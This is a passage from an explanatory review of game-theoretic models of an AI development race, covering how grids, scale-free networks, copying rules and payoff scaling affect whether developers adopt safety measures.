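In 1996, Doebeli and Timothy Killingback had found more cooperation on a grid in essentially the same game. Roca and colleagues trace the contradiction to the copying rule. Cooperation rose when agents always copied their best neighbour, but fell when an agent looked at one random neighbour and copied it only if it earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. Timing can matter too, as in an EvoLudo example where each agent cooperates with some probability instead of always or never. When all agents update simultaneously, those on the grid cooperate about 10% of the time, compared with 30% in a well-mixed population. When they update one at a time, the grid raises cooperation instead.

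Roca and colleagues explain why the grid tends to help cooperation in a stag hunt and harm it in a snowdrift game. An agent's payoff depends on the share of cooperators among its neighbours, and clustering makes this share higher around cooperators than in the population as a whole. In a stag hunt, part of the grid can therefore be above the tipping point while the population is still below it, and cooperation spreads outwards from there. In a snowdrift game, the population stops changing when the local share of cooperators reaches the equilibrium value, which leaves the overall share lower than it would be without clusters.

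In the late regime, the AI race includes snowdrift games, such as the case with *p_fo* = 0.3 and *p_r* = 0.35, where a well-mixed population settles at 58% safe. In this case, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so unsafe development is the cooperative strategy and a grid should shift the mixture towards safety. A formula by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Nowak, which Roca and colleagues reproduce, gives an estimate of about 65% safe with four neighbours, pairwise copying and weak selection. By the developers' own payoffs, this is a small move in the wrong direction. The formula describes random networks in which everyone has four links, so it is only a rough guide for a grid.

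### The AI race on a grid

Cimpeanu and colleagues placed developers on a 32 × 32 grid, each with four neighbours, and found almost the same outcome as in their well-mixed population, in both early and late races. The one improvement they single out is that some safe development appeared at the top of the early dilemma zone, where the well-mixed population had none. Results were very similar with eight neighbours per developer, and also with simultaneous updating. They conclude that giving every developer the same number of links does not reduce the need for regulation in an early race.

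Comparing payoffs along the border of a safe cluster shows why the effect is small, which may be surprising after Nowak and May. In the simplified early race, a safe developer earns 1/2 from each safe neighbour and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns *q* from each safe neighbour and *q*/2 from each unsafe one, where *q* is again *s*(1 − *p_r*).

On a straight edge, a safe developer has three safe neighbours and earns 3/2. The unsafe developer opposite has one safe neighbour and three unsafe ones, so it earns *q* + 3*q*/2 = 5*q*/2. At the corner of a rectangular block, a safe developer has two safe neighbours and earns 1, while the unsafe developers next to it still earn 5*q*/2.

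Real clusters also have ragged edges, where an extra row of safe developers stops partway along. The last safe developer in that row and the unsafe developer just beyond it each have two safe and two unsafe neighbours. The safe one earns 1 and the unsafe one earns 3*q*.

| Place on the border | Safe developer earns | Unsafe neighbour earns | Safe earns more if *q* is below | *p_r* for *s* = 1.5 |
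|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight edge | 3/2 | 5*q*/2 | 0.60 | Above 0.60 |
| Corner | 1 | 5*q*/2 | 0.40 | Above 0.73 |
| End of an extra row | 1 | 3*q* | 0.33 | Above 0.78 |

At *p_r* = 0.65, a block of safe developers grows along its sides but shrinks at its corners. With the round payoffs included and the other parameters as in the earlier worked example, a safe developer on a straight edge earns 154.8, while the unsafe one opposite earns 133.2. A safe developer at a corner earns only 105.6, less than the 133.2 its unsafe neighbours each earn. With β = 1, these differences are large enough that a developer who compares itself with a better-off neighbour is practically certain to copy it.

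The condition for the end of a row is the same as the one for risk dominance in a well-mixed population, because both developers at the end of the row face an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. On a grid, safe developers inside a cluster have plenty of safe neighbours, but those on the border, where safe and unsafe developers compete, have fewer.

A small advantage remains when *q* is between 1/3 and 0.4. The last safe developer in a row then turns unsafe if it looks at the unsafe developer beyond the end, but not if it looks at the one in front of it. The unsafe developer beyond the end turns safe if it looks at the safe developer behind it, who earns 3/2. Each change depends on drawing one particular neighbour out of four, so the row is equally likely to grow or shrink. Corners stay safe, and straight edges keep producing new safe outgrowths. Between 0.4 and 0.5, the row shrinks twice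 as often as it grows, and corners turn unsafe too. Above 0.5, the row only shrinks, because the unsafe developer beyond the end earns more than any of its safe neighbours. For *s* = 1.5, the favourable range is *p_r* between 0.73 and 0.78, where Cimpeanu and colleagues saw their slight gain.

These comparisons give only an approximate boundary, because they leave out two effects that only a simulation can account for together. They start from an existing cluster, whereas the simulations start from a random scatter. They also ignore what happens when outgrowths meet, and straight edges produce outgrowths up to *q* = 0.6.

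The same geometry gives a different result if developers copy their highest-earning neighbour. In a safe block at least three developers wide, a corner developer has safe neighbours who earn 3/2. It stays safe as long as this exceeds 5*q*/2, which holds up to *q* = 0.6 instead of 0.4. Under the Fermi rule, the developer looks at only one random neighbour, so it may copy an unsafe one even when a safe neighbour earns more.

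### Why eight neighbours did not help more

The eight-neighbour result needs a separate explanation, because Roca and colleagues found that extra neighbours of this kind can help a lot, with the eight-neighbour grid strongly promoting cooperation in stag hunts. Two neighbours of the same agent are neighbours of each other with probability 3/7 on an eight-neighbour grid, but never on a four-neighbour grid. On the eight-neighbour grid, a newly converted cooperator therefore tends to have other cooperators around it already, so clusters hold together better. Roca and colleagues found that grids differed clearly from random networks with equally many links only when an agent's neighbours could also be neighbours of each other.

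One of their examples is equivalent to an early race with *q* = 0.39. In a well-mixed population, its tipping point is 65% cooperators, so a population that starts half and half should end up defecting. On the eight-neighbour grid, cooperators took over completely from the same start.

In the AI race, however, such a gain covers very little of the parameter range. A given *q* corresponds to a disaster probability of *p_r* = 1 − *q*/*s*. At *s* = 1.5, *q* = 0.39 gives 0.74, compared with a well-mixed boundary of 0.78. Cimpeanu and colleagues varied this probability in steps of 0.05, so 0.75 is the only value they tried between the two. The shift is even smaller when unsafe development is faster, at about 0.01 for *s* = 5. A strong effect in Roca and colleagues' simulations could therefore look negligible in a chart of the whole race.

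At any speed *s*, the lower three quarters of the dilemma zone are prisoner's dilemmas rather than stag hunts. A grid had almost no effect in these games unless agents copied their best neighbour. Even if a grid resolved the dilemma in every stag hunt, the dilemma would remain from 0.33 to 0.67 at *s* = 1.5.

Short runs may also blur the boundary. Cimpeanu and colleagues stopped after 1,000 generations on the grid and mention that some cases converged late. Roca and colleagues ran theirs for 10,000 and warn that grids of about 51 × 51 need well over 1,000, because clusters grow slowly when the two strategies are closely matched. A smaller grid and strong selection should speed up convergence, but some of the mixed outcomes near the boundary may come from runs that had not yet converged.

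### The structure coefficient

The border calculation assumes that a developer nearly always follows the higher payoff. When payoffs only slightly bias who copies whom, there is a simpler way to compare structures. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved that under such weak selection a single number, σ, can summarise the effect of the structure. In the notation of the race, safe development is more common than unsafe development over the long run if

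$$\sigma\,\Pi_{SS}+\Pi_{SU}>\Pi_{US}+\sigma\,\Pi_{UU}$$

This number is the structure coefficient. It depends on the interaction structure, the copying rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. When σ is 1, the condition is ordinary risk dominance. When σ is larger, encounters between developers with the same strategy count for more, as they would if like tended to meet like. With the simplified payoffs of the early race, the condition becomes

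$$q<\frac{\sigma}{2+\sigma}$$

For pairwise copying, in which a developer compares itself with one random neighbour, σ is 1 however many neighbours there are. Tarnita and colleagues state a value for this rule only in well-mixed populations, but the value for networks follows from Ohtsuki and Nowak's formula. The boundary for *s* = 1.5 therefore stays at 0.78. On this calculation, putting the race on a grid does not change which strategy is more common.

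Death-birth updating gives a different answer. The biological version removes a random individual, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their payoffs. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, also read it as social learning. A developer decides to rethink its policy and chooses among its neighbours' strategies, with better-paid ones more likely to win. Its own payoff plays no part in the choice. For *k* neighbours, the structure coefficient is

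$$\sigma=\frac{k+1}{k-1}$$

With four neighbours, σ is 5/3. Safety is then favoured when *q* is below 5/11, and the boundary for *s* = 1.5 moves from 0.78 to 0.70. (Roca and colleagues print the formula behind this value under the name of a related rule, apparently because they swapped two labels.)

The rules give different results because they compare different developers. In pairwise copying, a safe developer compares itself with an unsafe neighbour that has just beaten it in a race. Under death-birth updating, a developer's neighbours compete to replace it. These neighbours never race each other on a four-neighbour grid, so an unsafe one has not gained its payoff at the expense of a safe one.

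The formula for σ with *k* neighbours assumes weak selection, rare mutation and a population much larger than *k*. A population of 1,024 developers is large enough, since the finite-population version gives 1.66 instead of 1.67. Mutation matters more, as Tarnita and colleagues found when they simulated five agents in a ring. σ dropped from 1.4 to 1.27 when one update in five was random.

Weak selection is the assumption least suited to Cimpeanu and colleagues' early race. Rescaling the payoffs so that mutual safety is worth 1 more than mutual unsafety turns their β of 1 into about 33 near the upper boundary. Roca and colleagues tried values only up to 10 on that scale, and found that the grid had a much weaker effect at 0.1. The border calculation is therefore the better guide to the early simulations. In the late race with the stable mixture, payoffs are close together, so the rescaled β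 is only about 0.2 and the weak-selection formulas fit better.

Another condition is that developers copy the companies they compete with. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop this condition in *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices*. Their grid alternates investors with the agents they have to trust. Each player plays against its four nearest neighbours but copies only the four diagonal ones, who have the same role. They found that trust could survive if the trusted agents returned a moderate share of the money.

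An AI company might likewise compete with one group of firms and look to another for its safety practices. Tarnita and colleagues give a formula for this case under death-birth updating. If a developer competes with *h* others, can copy *g*, and *l* belong to both groups, then

$$\sigma=\frac{gh+l}{gh-l}$$

If a developer competes with four others and can imitate the same four, σ is 5/3 as before. If only two developers are in both groups, σ drops to 9/7 and the boundary for *s* = 1.5 is 0.74. If the groups do not overlap, σ is 1 and the boundary returns to 0.78. This formula is for games in which everyone has the same role, so it does not contradict Wang and colleagues' result on trust.

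The table below lists the boundaries for an early race with *s* = 1.5. The weak-selection rows show which strategy is more common in the long run, and the rows for strong selection or best-neighbour copying show whether safe clusters can spread.

| How a developer copies | Neighbours | Safety is favoured if *p_r* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Compares itself with anyone in a well-mixed population | All | 0.78 |
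| Compares itself with one random neighbour, weak selection | 4 or 8 | 0.78 |
| Compares itself with one random neighbour, strong selection | 4 | Roughly 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Chooses among neighbours by payoff (death-birth), weak selection | 4 | 0.70 |
| Chooses among neighbours by payoff (death-birth), weak selection | 8 | 0.74 |
| Copies its best neighbour | 8 | 0.70 |

The last row uses Roca and colleagues' condition for a straight border to advance. In their simulations, this condition separated full cooperation from full defection whether a third, half or two thirds of the agents cooperated at the start. With best-neighbour copying, the grid can therefore remove the strong dependence on the starting mix found in a well-mixed population.

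Extra neighbours help under one copying rule and hurt under another, so the number of links alone is not enough to predict how safe a population will be. Roca and colleagues doubt that general laws about spatial games exist and recommend modelling the particular game, copying rule and structure of each problem. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that grids hardly help safety when each developer compares itself with one random competitor. This result would apply to real companies only if they revise their safety policies in a similar way.

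## Scale-free networks, where a few developers have most of the links

Every developer on a grid has the same number of competitors, but real companies rarely do. Cimpeanu and colleagues also ran the AI race on networks where most developers have two or three links and a few have dozens. They found much less unsafe development on these networks and concluded that diversity among developers lessens the need for regulation. That conclusion depends on how the program scores a developer. In their main simulations, the score is the developer's total earnings from its races with all its competitors, so a developer with 50 competitors has 50 races to earn from.

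### How the networks grow

The number of links an agent has is its degree, so hubs are agents with a very high degree. The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of the same agent are also neighbours of each other. In a scale-free network, the share of agents with degree *k* follows a power law:

$$P(k)\propto k^{-\gamma}$$

When γ is 3, agents with 40 links are one-eighth as common as agents with 20. This decline is slow compared with that in an ordinary random network, where an agent with 40 links would practically never occur if agents had four links on average.

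In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, Barabási and Albert found power laws of this kind among film actors who had worked together, web pages, scientific citations and a power grid, with exponents between about 2 and 4. They proposed a growth process to explain them. The network starts with a few agents, and newcomers arrive one at a time, each forming *m* links to agents already there. An existing agent's chance of getting a new link is proportional to the number it already has, so well-connected agents gain new ones faster. When they let newcomers choose at random instead, the power law disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the number of agents fixed and only added links, because eventually every agent was linked to every other.

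Cimpeanu and colleagues set *m*, the number of links each new agent forms, to 2, which gives an average degree of 4 because every link has two ends. In a large network of this kind, half of the agents have only two links and about 1.4% have 20 or more. Barabási and Albert's growth formula gives the oldest agent in a network of 1,000 about 63 links.

The second type of network follows a model by Sergey Dorogovtsev, José Mendes and Alexander Samukhin (DMS). Each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the agents at both ends. This also favours hubs, because an agent with more links is more likely to be at one end of the link picked. A large DMS network therefore has the same degree distribution as a Barabási-Albert network, but every newcomer forms a triangle with the two agents it connects to. Its average clustering coefficient is about 0.74, compared with 3/7 on the eight-neighbour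 grid and nearly zero in a large Barabási-Albert network.

When a network has only 1,000 agents, "scale-free" describes the rule used to grow it better than the network that results. According to the review *Evolution of networks*, a power law is convincing only if it holds over two or three powers of ten, which takes a network of roughly 100,000 members when the exponent is 3.

### How a hub spreads its strategy

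Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that scale-free networks strongly promote cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) compared the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game in populations of 10,000 agents. In all three games, cooperation increased as the numbers of links became more unequal. It increased further when the hubs, the agents with the most links, were linked to one another. They tend to be in the Barabási-Albert model, where the oldest agents become the hubs. Shuffling the links while keeping each agent's number of links the same removed part of the gain.

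A star, with one hub linked to *k* outer agents who have no other links, is enough to show how this works. In the earlier example, where the disaster probability is 0.5, two safe developers who meet earn 51 each, and two unsafe ones earn 38.25 each. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe developer earns 1.8 and the unsafe one earns 75.6.

An unsafe hub among safe outer agents earns 75.6*k*, while each of them earns 1.8. They copy the hub, and its income falls to 38.25*k*. A safe hub whose outer agents copy it ends up with 51*k*. Imitation therefore halves the income of an unsafe hub and raises that of a safe one. For a star with 20 outer agents, the payoffs are:

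| Hub | Outer agents | Hub's total | Hub's average per link | Each outer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | All safe | 1,512 | 75.6 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | All unsafe | 765 | 38.25 | 38.25 |
| Safe | All unsafe | 36 | 1.8 | 75.6 |
| Safe | Half safe | 528 | 26.4 | 51 if safe, 75.6 if unsafe |
| Safe | All safe | 1,020 | 51 | 51 |

An outer agent can out-earn a safe hub only if nearly all of the outer agents are unsafe. If even one of the 20 is safe, the hub earns 51 + 19 × 1.8 = 85.2, more than the 75.6 that an unsafe outer agent earns. Since about half of the agents start out safe, a hub of this size almost always out-earns its outer agents, whichever strategy it plays, and they end up copying it. An isolated star therefore keeps the strategy its hub had at the start. This is an improvement on the well-mixed population, where everyone turns unsafe at this disaster probability, but the star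 itself doesn't favour safety.

The advantage for safety appears when two hubs are linked to each other, a pattern that the review *Evolutionary games on graphs* treats as typical of scale-free networks. Suppose a safe hub and an unsafe hub each have 20 outer agents that have already copied their hub. The safe hub earns 20 × 51 + 1.8 = 1,021.8, and the unsafe one earns 20 × 38.25 + 75.6 = 840.6. When the unsafe hub compares itself with the safe one, it turns safe, and its outer agents follow. The unsafe hub would need at least 25 outer agents to earn more than the safe hub, which would then switch instead.

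The outcome depends on when the two hubs compare payoffs. At the start, when half of the outer agents are safe, the unsafe hub earns 1,138.5 (plus its income from the other hub) and the safe one only 528, so a comparison then would spread unsafe development. The hubs seldom compare that early. An outer agent's only neighbour is its hub, so it considers the hub about once per generation, while a hub with 21 links considers any particular neighbour about once in 21 generations. By then, most outer agents have copied their hub. Outer agents in a real scale-free network have at least one other link, which slows the copying.

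*Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) shows the same sequence in a full simulation. Groups of agents with the same strategy form around each hub, and then cooperating hubs convert defecting ones. In one run, the last defecting hub switched after about 16,000 generations, and cooperation across the network jumped soon afterwards.

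The star also predicts that hubs should help most at the upper end of the dilemma zone. Once the outer agents have copied their hub, a safe hub earns 3% more than an equally large unsafe hub at *p_r* = 0.35, 33% more at 0.5, 90% more at 0.65 and three times as much at 0.78. Near the bottom of the zone, an unsafe hub therefore wins if it has slightly more links than its safe rival, and the outcome depends mostly on which strategy the largest hubs had at the start.

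### The AI race on scale-free networks

When Cimpeanu and colleagues ran early races on Barabási-Albert and DMS networks, safe development appeared across a much wider range of disaster probabilities than in a well-mixed population or on a grid. The dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear, and they still recommend regulation within it. Their sample runs fit the prediction from the star. The network helped safety little at the low end of the zone, somewhat at *p_r* = 0.5, and most at 0.65 and 0.78.

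Developers counted as hubs if they had at least a third as many links as the best-connected developer, which should be roughly a dozen out of 1,000 on networks of this size. In the dilemma zone, hubs were safer than other developers, most clearly at the higher disaster probabilities. In the innovation zone, where everyone does better with unsafe development, hubs led the move towards it. This influence makes hubs an obvious place for committed safe developers.

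DMS networks, which have many triangles, produced more safety than Barabási-Albert networks. One likely reason is that two linked hubs in a DMS network share many neighbours. A hub that has just turned safe is vulnerable while its outer agents are still unsafe. In the two-star example, the hub then earns 20 × 1.8 + 51 = 87, barely more than the 75.6 each outer agent earns, and with fewer than 14 outer agents it would earn less than each of them. If the hub shares neighbours with a safe hub, some of those neighbours are probably safe already, and each safe one adds 51 to its earnings rather than 1.8.

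Clustering may not be the cause, however. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) compared scale-free networks with identical degrees and found that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma may not depend on clustering. Clustering among the hubs reduced cooperation, and direct links between hubs made it fragile, contrary to what Santos and colleagues found. The two kinds of network in the AI simulations may also differ in which agents have links to hubs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of clustering.

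In late races with close monitoring, developers in a well-mixed population chose safety more often than was best for their own payoffs. At *p_fo* = 0.6, this happened when the disaster probability was below 0.22. On scale-free networks, more developers were unsafe in this range, so Cimpeanu and colleagues see little need to encourage risk-taking. But some unsafe development also persisted above 0.22, where safety pays better.

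The star explains most of this pattern. At *p_r* = 0.1, an unsafe hub among unsafe outer agents earns 1.15 per link and a safe hub among safe ones earns 1, so unsafe hubs now have the advantage. At *p_r* = 0.3, the unsafe hub earns only 0.90 per link, but it can still out-earn a safe hub if it has about 12% more links. Having more links therefore keeps some hubs unsafe in a population that would otherwise become entirely safe. But Cimpeanu and colleagues report that hubs tended towards unsafe development in both cases, and the star does not explain why they did so at 0.3.

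### What happens when payoffs are averaged

Cimpeanu and colleagues then repeated the simulations with each developer's total payoff divided by its number of links. The results nearly matched those for the well-mixed population and the grid. Outcomes were still slightly better in the early dilemma zone, but one part of the late regime had more undesirable unsafe development than with either of the other structures.

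The averages in the star table show why. With averaging, a safe hub earns at most 51, however many links it has, while an unsafe outer agent linked to it earns 75.6. The hub turns unsafe as soon as it compares payoffs with such an agent. In the simplified early race, a safe hub can out-earn an unsafe outer agent only when *q* is below 1/2 and the safe share of the hub's neighbours is above 2*q*. For *s* = 1.5, *q* is below 1/2 only when the disaster probability is above 0.67. At a probability of 0.78, two thirds of the hub's neighbours must already be safe.

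Averaging payoffs does not change the network. Hubs keep all their links, the triangles remain, and each developer can copy the same neighbours as before. Unequal numbers of links therefore cannot be enough to protect safety, and hubs must also earn far more than everyone else.

Szolnoki and colleagues traced the transition between the two ways of scoring. They gave each agent a payoff of

$$\alpha P+(1-\alpha)\frac{P}{k}$$

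where *P* is its total over *k* links, so α = 1 means summed payoffs and α = 0 means averaged ones. They used Nowak and May's prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 1 and a defector earns *T* from a cooperator. With summed payoffs, cooperators dominated for every *T* between 1 and 2. As α decreased, cooperation declined steadily, and at α = 0 it practically died out for *T* above 1.2, much as it does when everyone has equally many links.

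Even when α was close to 0 and most agents defected, cooperators held most of the hubs, because a tiny advantage from having more links was enough. But those hubs changed strategy too often for cooperation to spread from them. Strategies passed from well-connected agents to poorly connected ones whenever α was above 0, and in the opposite direction with full averaging.

The comparison between structures is weakened by differences in population size and run length. The scale-free networks ran for ten times as many generations as the others, which could matter because unsafe hubs may take a long time to switch. But the gain disappeared in the averaged runs, which used the same number of developers and generations as the summed ones, so size and run length cannot have produced it by themselves. Santos and colleagues also found that their results held from about 100 agents to 100,000, although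 chance made them less clear in the smallest populations.

This check is less clear for late races, where averaging also weakens selection because payoffs per link differ by less than 1. At *p_fo* = 0.6 and *p_r* = 0.1, a safe developer earns 0.51 more on average than an unsafe one if both have equally many safe and unsafe neighbours. With β = 1, the unsafe developer copies the safe one with a probability of only 0.62, so some of the extra unsafe development could be noise. In early races the payoffs differ by tens, so developers still nearly always copy whoever earns more.

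### What an extra competitor is worth

Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, point out that summing payoffs reflects real differences in how many contacts and opportunities people have, which is why most papers had used it. Averaging reflects, roughly, that someone with many contacts has less time for each and that keeping up a relationship takes effort.

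They also proved that summed payoffs have an awkward property. In a well-mixed population, adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing, because only differences matter. On a network, adding an amount *a* to every payoff raises the total of an agent with *k* links by *ak*. The difference between two agents then changes by

$$a\,(k_A-k_B)$$

so the outcome depends on the level of the payoffs as well as on the conflict between the strategies. A game with high payoffs all round gives hubs an advantage that has nothing to do with how they play.

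The early race is such a game, since each link brings a developer 38.25 even when both developers are unsafe. To remove this kind of advantage, Luthi and colleagues propose subtracting from each payoff the amount a player can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. In this race, a developer can guarantee itself 38.25 by being unsafe. Subtracting that leaves 12.75 for each of two safe developers, 0 for each of two unsafe ones, 37.35 for an unsafe developer that meets a safe one, and −36.45 for the safe one. A safe hub with 20 outer agents then needs 16 of them to be safe, rather than one, before it earns more than an unsafe outer agent. In a population that starts half safe, most safe hubs would have negative payoffs and turn unsafe.

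Luthi and colleagues still found a fair amount of cooperation with their scheme, but in milder games. Santos and colleagues likewise scaled their games so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, and let the payoff of a cooperator who meets a defector go down to −1. On that scale, the payoff of a safe developer who meets an unsafe one in the simplified early race is

$$-\frac{q}{1-q}$$

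This equals −1 when *q* is 1/2 and −3 in the worked example. The prisoner's dilemma part of the dilemma zone, which makes up three quarters of it, therefore lies outside the range that Santos and colleagues explored. They found that a negative value of this quantity was the main threat to cooperation. The high level of the payoffs probably contributes a lot to the success of safe hubs in the AI simulations.

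Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, made the opposite change by adding a cost for each link. He used the same prisoner's dilemma as Szolnoki and colleagues to compare scale-free networks of 5,000 agents with random networks in which every agent had eight links. The scale-free networks kept their usual advantage when the cost was below 0.24 per link. At 0.3, they did better only for *T* up to 1.4. At 1, which equals the payoff from mutual cooperation, the advantage was gone, because hubs earned less than other agents and copied them. The cost made no difference on the random networks, since every agent paid the same amount.

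The link cost at which a hub loses its advantage depends on the race. Suppose each link costs both developers *h* per round in the early example, and half of a safe hub's 20 outer agents are safe. The hub out-earns an unsafe outer agent only if *h* is below about 24, which is six times the value of the market in each round. An unsafe hub in the same position keeps its lead until *h* reaches about 58, so at costs between these values only safe hubs would lose their lead. Hubs in early races can thus keep their lead at much larger link costs than Masuda's results might suggest. In the late example with *p_fo* = 0.6 and *p_r* = 0.1, by contrast, an unsafe hub loses its lead at a cost of about 1 per link, which equals the cost of safety.

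For AI developers, the choice between summing and averaging depends on how many prizes there are. With summed payoffs, a developer with 63 competitors enters 63 separate races and can win 63 prizes of 10,000. This might describe a large company that sells AI products in many unrelated markets, but not one that competes with 63 others to reach a single breakthrough first. Averaging is closer to the single-breakthrough case, though still an approximation. Han and colleagues found that safety became harder to sustain when more teams raced for the same prize.

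The claim that diversity lessens the need for regulation is therefore too general. The simulations support only the narrower claim that, in early races, developers may need less regulation if the best-connected ones also earn much more in total and the others imitate them for that reason. Cimpeanu and colleagues report the averaged results in their full paper, and mention that averaging could represent the cost of maintaining links. Their short summary, *Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development*, repeats the general claim without the averaged results.

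Other modelling choices can also reverse the ranking of networks. In *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation* (2023), cooperation had more difficulty taking over on networks where agents had unequal numbers of links if all agents revised their strategies equally often, as they do in the AI simulations. When agents with more links revised less often, scale-free networks became the best of four structures and the grid the worst, because a cooperating hub that seldom changes its strategy gives its neighbours time to copy it. In the model in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks* (2010), scale-free networks were the least favourable to cooperation and regular networks the most. Cooperation was less likely to succeed when agents' neighbours had many links, as they do in a scale-free network, where many agents have a hub as a neighbour.

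Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest increasing diversity in the network as a way out of the race, for instance by letting an outside decision-maker change who is linked to whom. But more inequality in the number of links may not always be better. In *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017) found that cooperation in large networks needs some inequality but does best at a moderate level. The two scale-free models in the AI simulations have the same average degree and exponent, so they don't show what level would be best for an AI race.

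## Choosing the benefits, costs and selection intensity

Nearly all the simulations described so far use a market worth 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and a prize of 10,000. These numbers are examples rather than estimates. Han and colleagues require only that safety costs something, that unsafe development is faster, and that the prize is far larger than the benefit of one round. They varied the length of the race because AI experts disagree widely in surveys about how soon each field will reach its goal. Cimpeanu and colleagues kept the same benefits and costs.

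| Parameter | Usual value | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| *b*, market benefit per round | 4 | Late races, through its ratio to *c* |
| *c*, cost of safety per round | 1 | Late races, through its ratio to *b* |
| *B*, prize | 10,000 | The regime, through *B*/*W* |
| *W*, steps to the prize | 100 or 1,000,000 | The regime, through *B*/*W* |
| *s*, speed of unsafe development | 1 to 5, most often 1.5 | Both early boundaries and one late boundary |
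| *p_fo*, probability of being found out | 0 to 1 | Both late boundaries |
| *p_r*, probability of disaster | 0 to 1 | Which zone a race falls in |
| β, selection intensity | 0.1 or 1 | How reliably developers copy whoever earns more |
| μ, mutation rate | 0 or very small | Whether the starting mix still matters in the end |
| *Z*, number of developers | 100, 1,000 or 1,024 | How much chance matters |

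Some of these numbers are redundant. Multiplying *b*, *c* and *B* by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every copying probability unchanged. The prize and the number of steps enter the payoffs of AS and AU only as *B*/*W*, so doubling the prize has the same effect as halving the number of steps.

The ratio of *b* to *c* determines whether two safe developers make money on their products in each round. At the usual values, each earns 2 from the market and spends half of it on safety. If safety cost more than 2, both would lose money.

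### Where the benefits and costs matter

The early boundaries, 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), do not contain *b*, *c* or *B* because their derivation drops the round payoffs. Restoring those payoffs makes little difference. With *s* = 1.5 and *p_fo* = 0.5, the exact boundaries are 0.33 and 0.77. Doubling *c* moves them to 0.35 and 0.78, even though two safe developers then spend everything they earn from their products on safety. Doubling *b* instead moves them to 0.32 and 0.75. Raising the speed *s* from 1.5 to 2 has a much larger effect, moving the boundaries to about 0.50 and 0.83.

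In a late race, the cost of safety can decide the outcome. This example uses *p_fo* = 0.3, *p_r* = 0.5 and *s* = 1.5, and omits the prize, which adds less than 0.01 per round. Against a safe opponent, a safe developer earns 1 and an unsafe developer earns 0.84. Against an unsafe opponent, they earn 1.32 and 0.91. Safe developers earn more against either opponent, and two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, so the race is in the compliance zone.

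Raising *c* to 1.5 lowers the safe developer's payoffs to 0.50 and 0.82 and leaves the unsafe payoffs unchanged. Unsafe development is now better against either opponent and also gives the developers a higher collective payoff, which moves the race into the innovation zone.

| *c* | Safety pays developers better when *p_r* is above | AS is risk-dominant when *p_r* is above | Zone at *p_r* = 0.5 |
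|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.05 | Compliance |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.34 | Compliance |
| 1.25 | 0.59 | 0.48 | Dilemma (too much safety) |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 | Innovation |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | Innovation |

Each increase of 0.1 in the cost of safety moves both boundaries up by 0.05 to 0.06. A smaller market has the same effect as a higher cost, so lowering *b* from 4 to 2.67 with *c* still at 1 also puts the example in the innovation zone.

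In late races, speed affects the boundary for AS, because Han and colleagues' formula for it contains *s*. Their statement that speed does not influence the zones in these races is true of the boundary above which safety gives developers a higher payoff, and of the boundary for their conditional strategy. At *p_fo* = 0.3 and *c* = 1, raising *s* from 1.5 to 5 moves the AS boundary from 0.34 to 0.60. Safety gives the higher payoff above 0.45, so in a population of only AS and AU the dilemma changes from too much safety to too little.

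Races of intermediate length need the full formulas. The next table uses *p_fo* = 0.6 and *s* = 1.5, with *b*, *c* and *B* at their usual values.

| Steps to the prize | Prize per step | Safety pays developers better when *p_r* is above | AS is risk-dominant when *p_r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
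| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0 |

The first boundary hardly moves, but the second falls steadily and crosses it at about 8,200 steps. In the dilemma zone, shorter races have too little safety and longer ones have too much. At a disaster probability of 0.4, a race needs outside support for safety at 2,500 steps but not at 10,000. So Han and colleagues are too optimistic about races of a few thousand steps when they conclude that regulators need to know only whether a race is early or late, not its exact length.

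### What a selection intensity of 1 means

The selection intensity β can only be interpreted together with the payoffs, because the Fermi rule depends only on the product of β and the payoff gap. In the early worked example, if everyone has equally many safe and unsafe opponents, an unsafe developer earns about 30.5 more per game than a safe one. With that gap, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one copies it with probability 0.955 at β = 0.1, while at β = 1 the chance that it doesn't copy is about one in 18 trillion.

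In the late race with *p_fo* = 0.6 and *p_r* = 0.1, the gap is only about 0.5, this time in favour of safety, so copying is noisy even at β = 1 and almost random at β = 0.1.

Adding up payoffs over several opponents multiplies the payoff gap between strategies. The table shows how likely a developer is to copy the strategy with the higher payoff when every developer has about as many safe opponents as unsafe ones.

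| Race | How the program scores developers | Payoff gap | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Average per game | 30.5 | 0.955 | Practically 1 |
| Early | Sum over 4 opponents | 122 | Practically 1 | Practically 1 |
| Late | Average per game | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Late | Sum over 4 opponents | 2 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Late | Sum over 99 opponents | 50 | 0.99 | Practically 1 |

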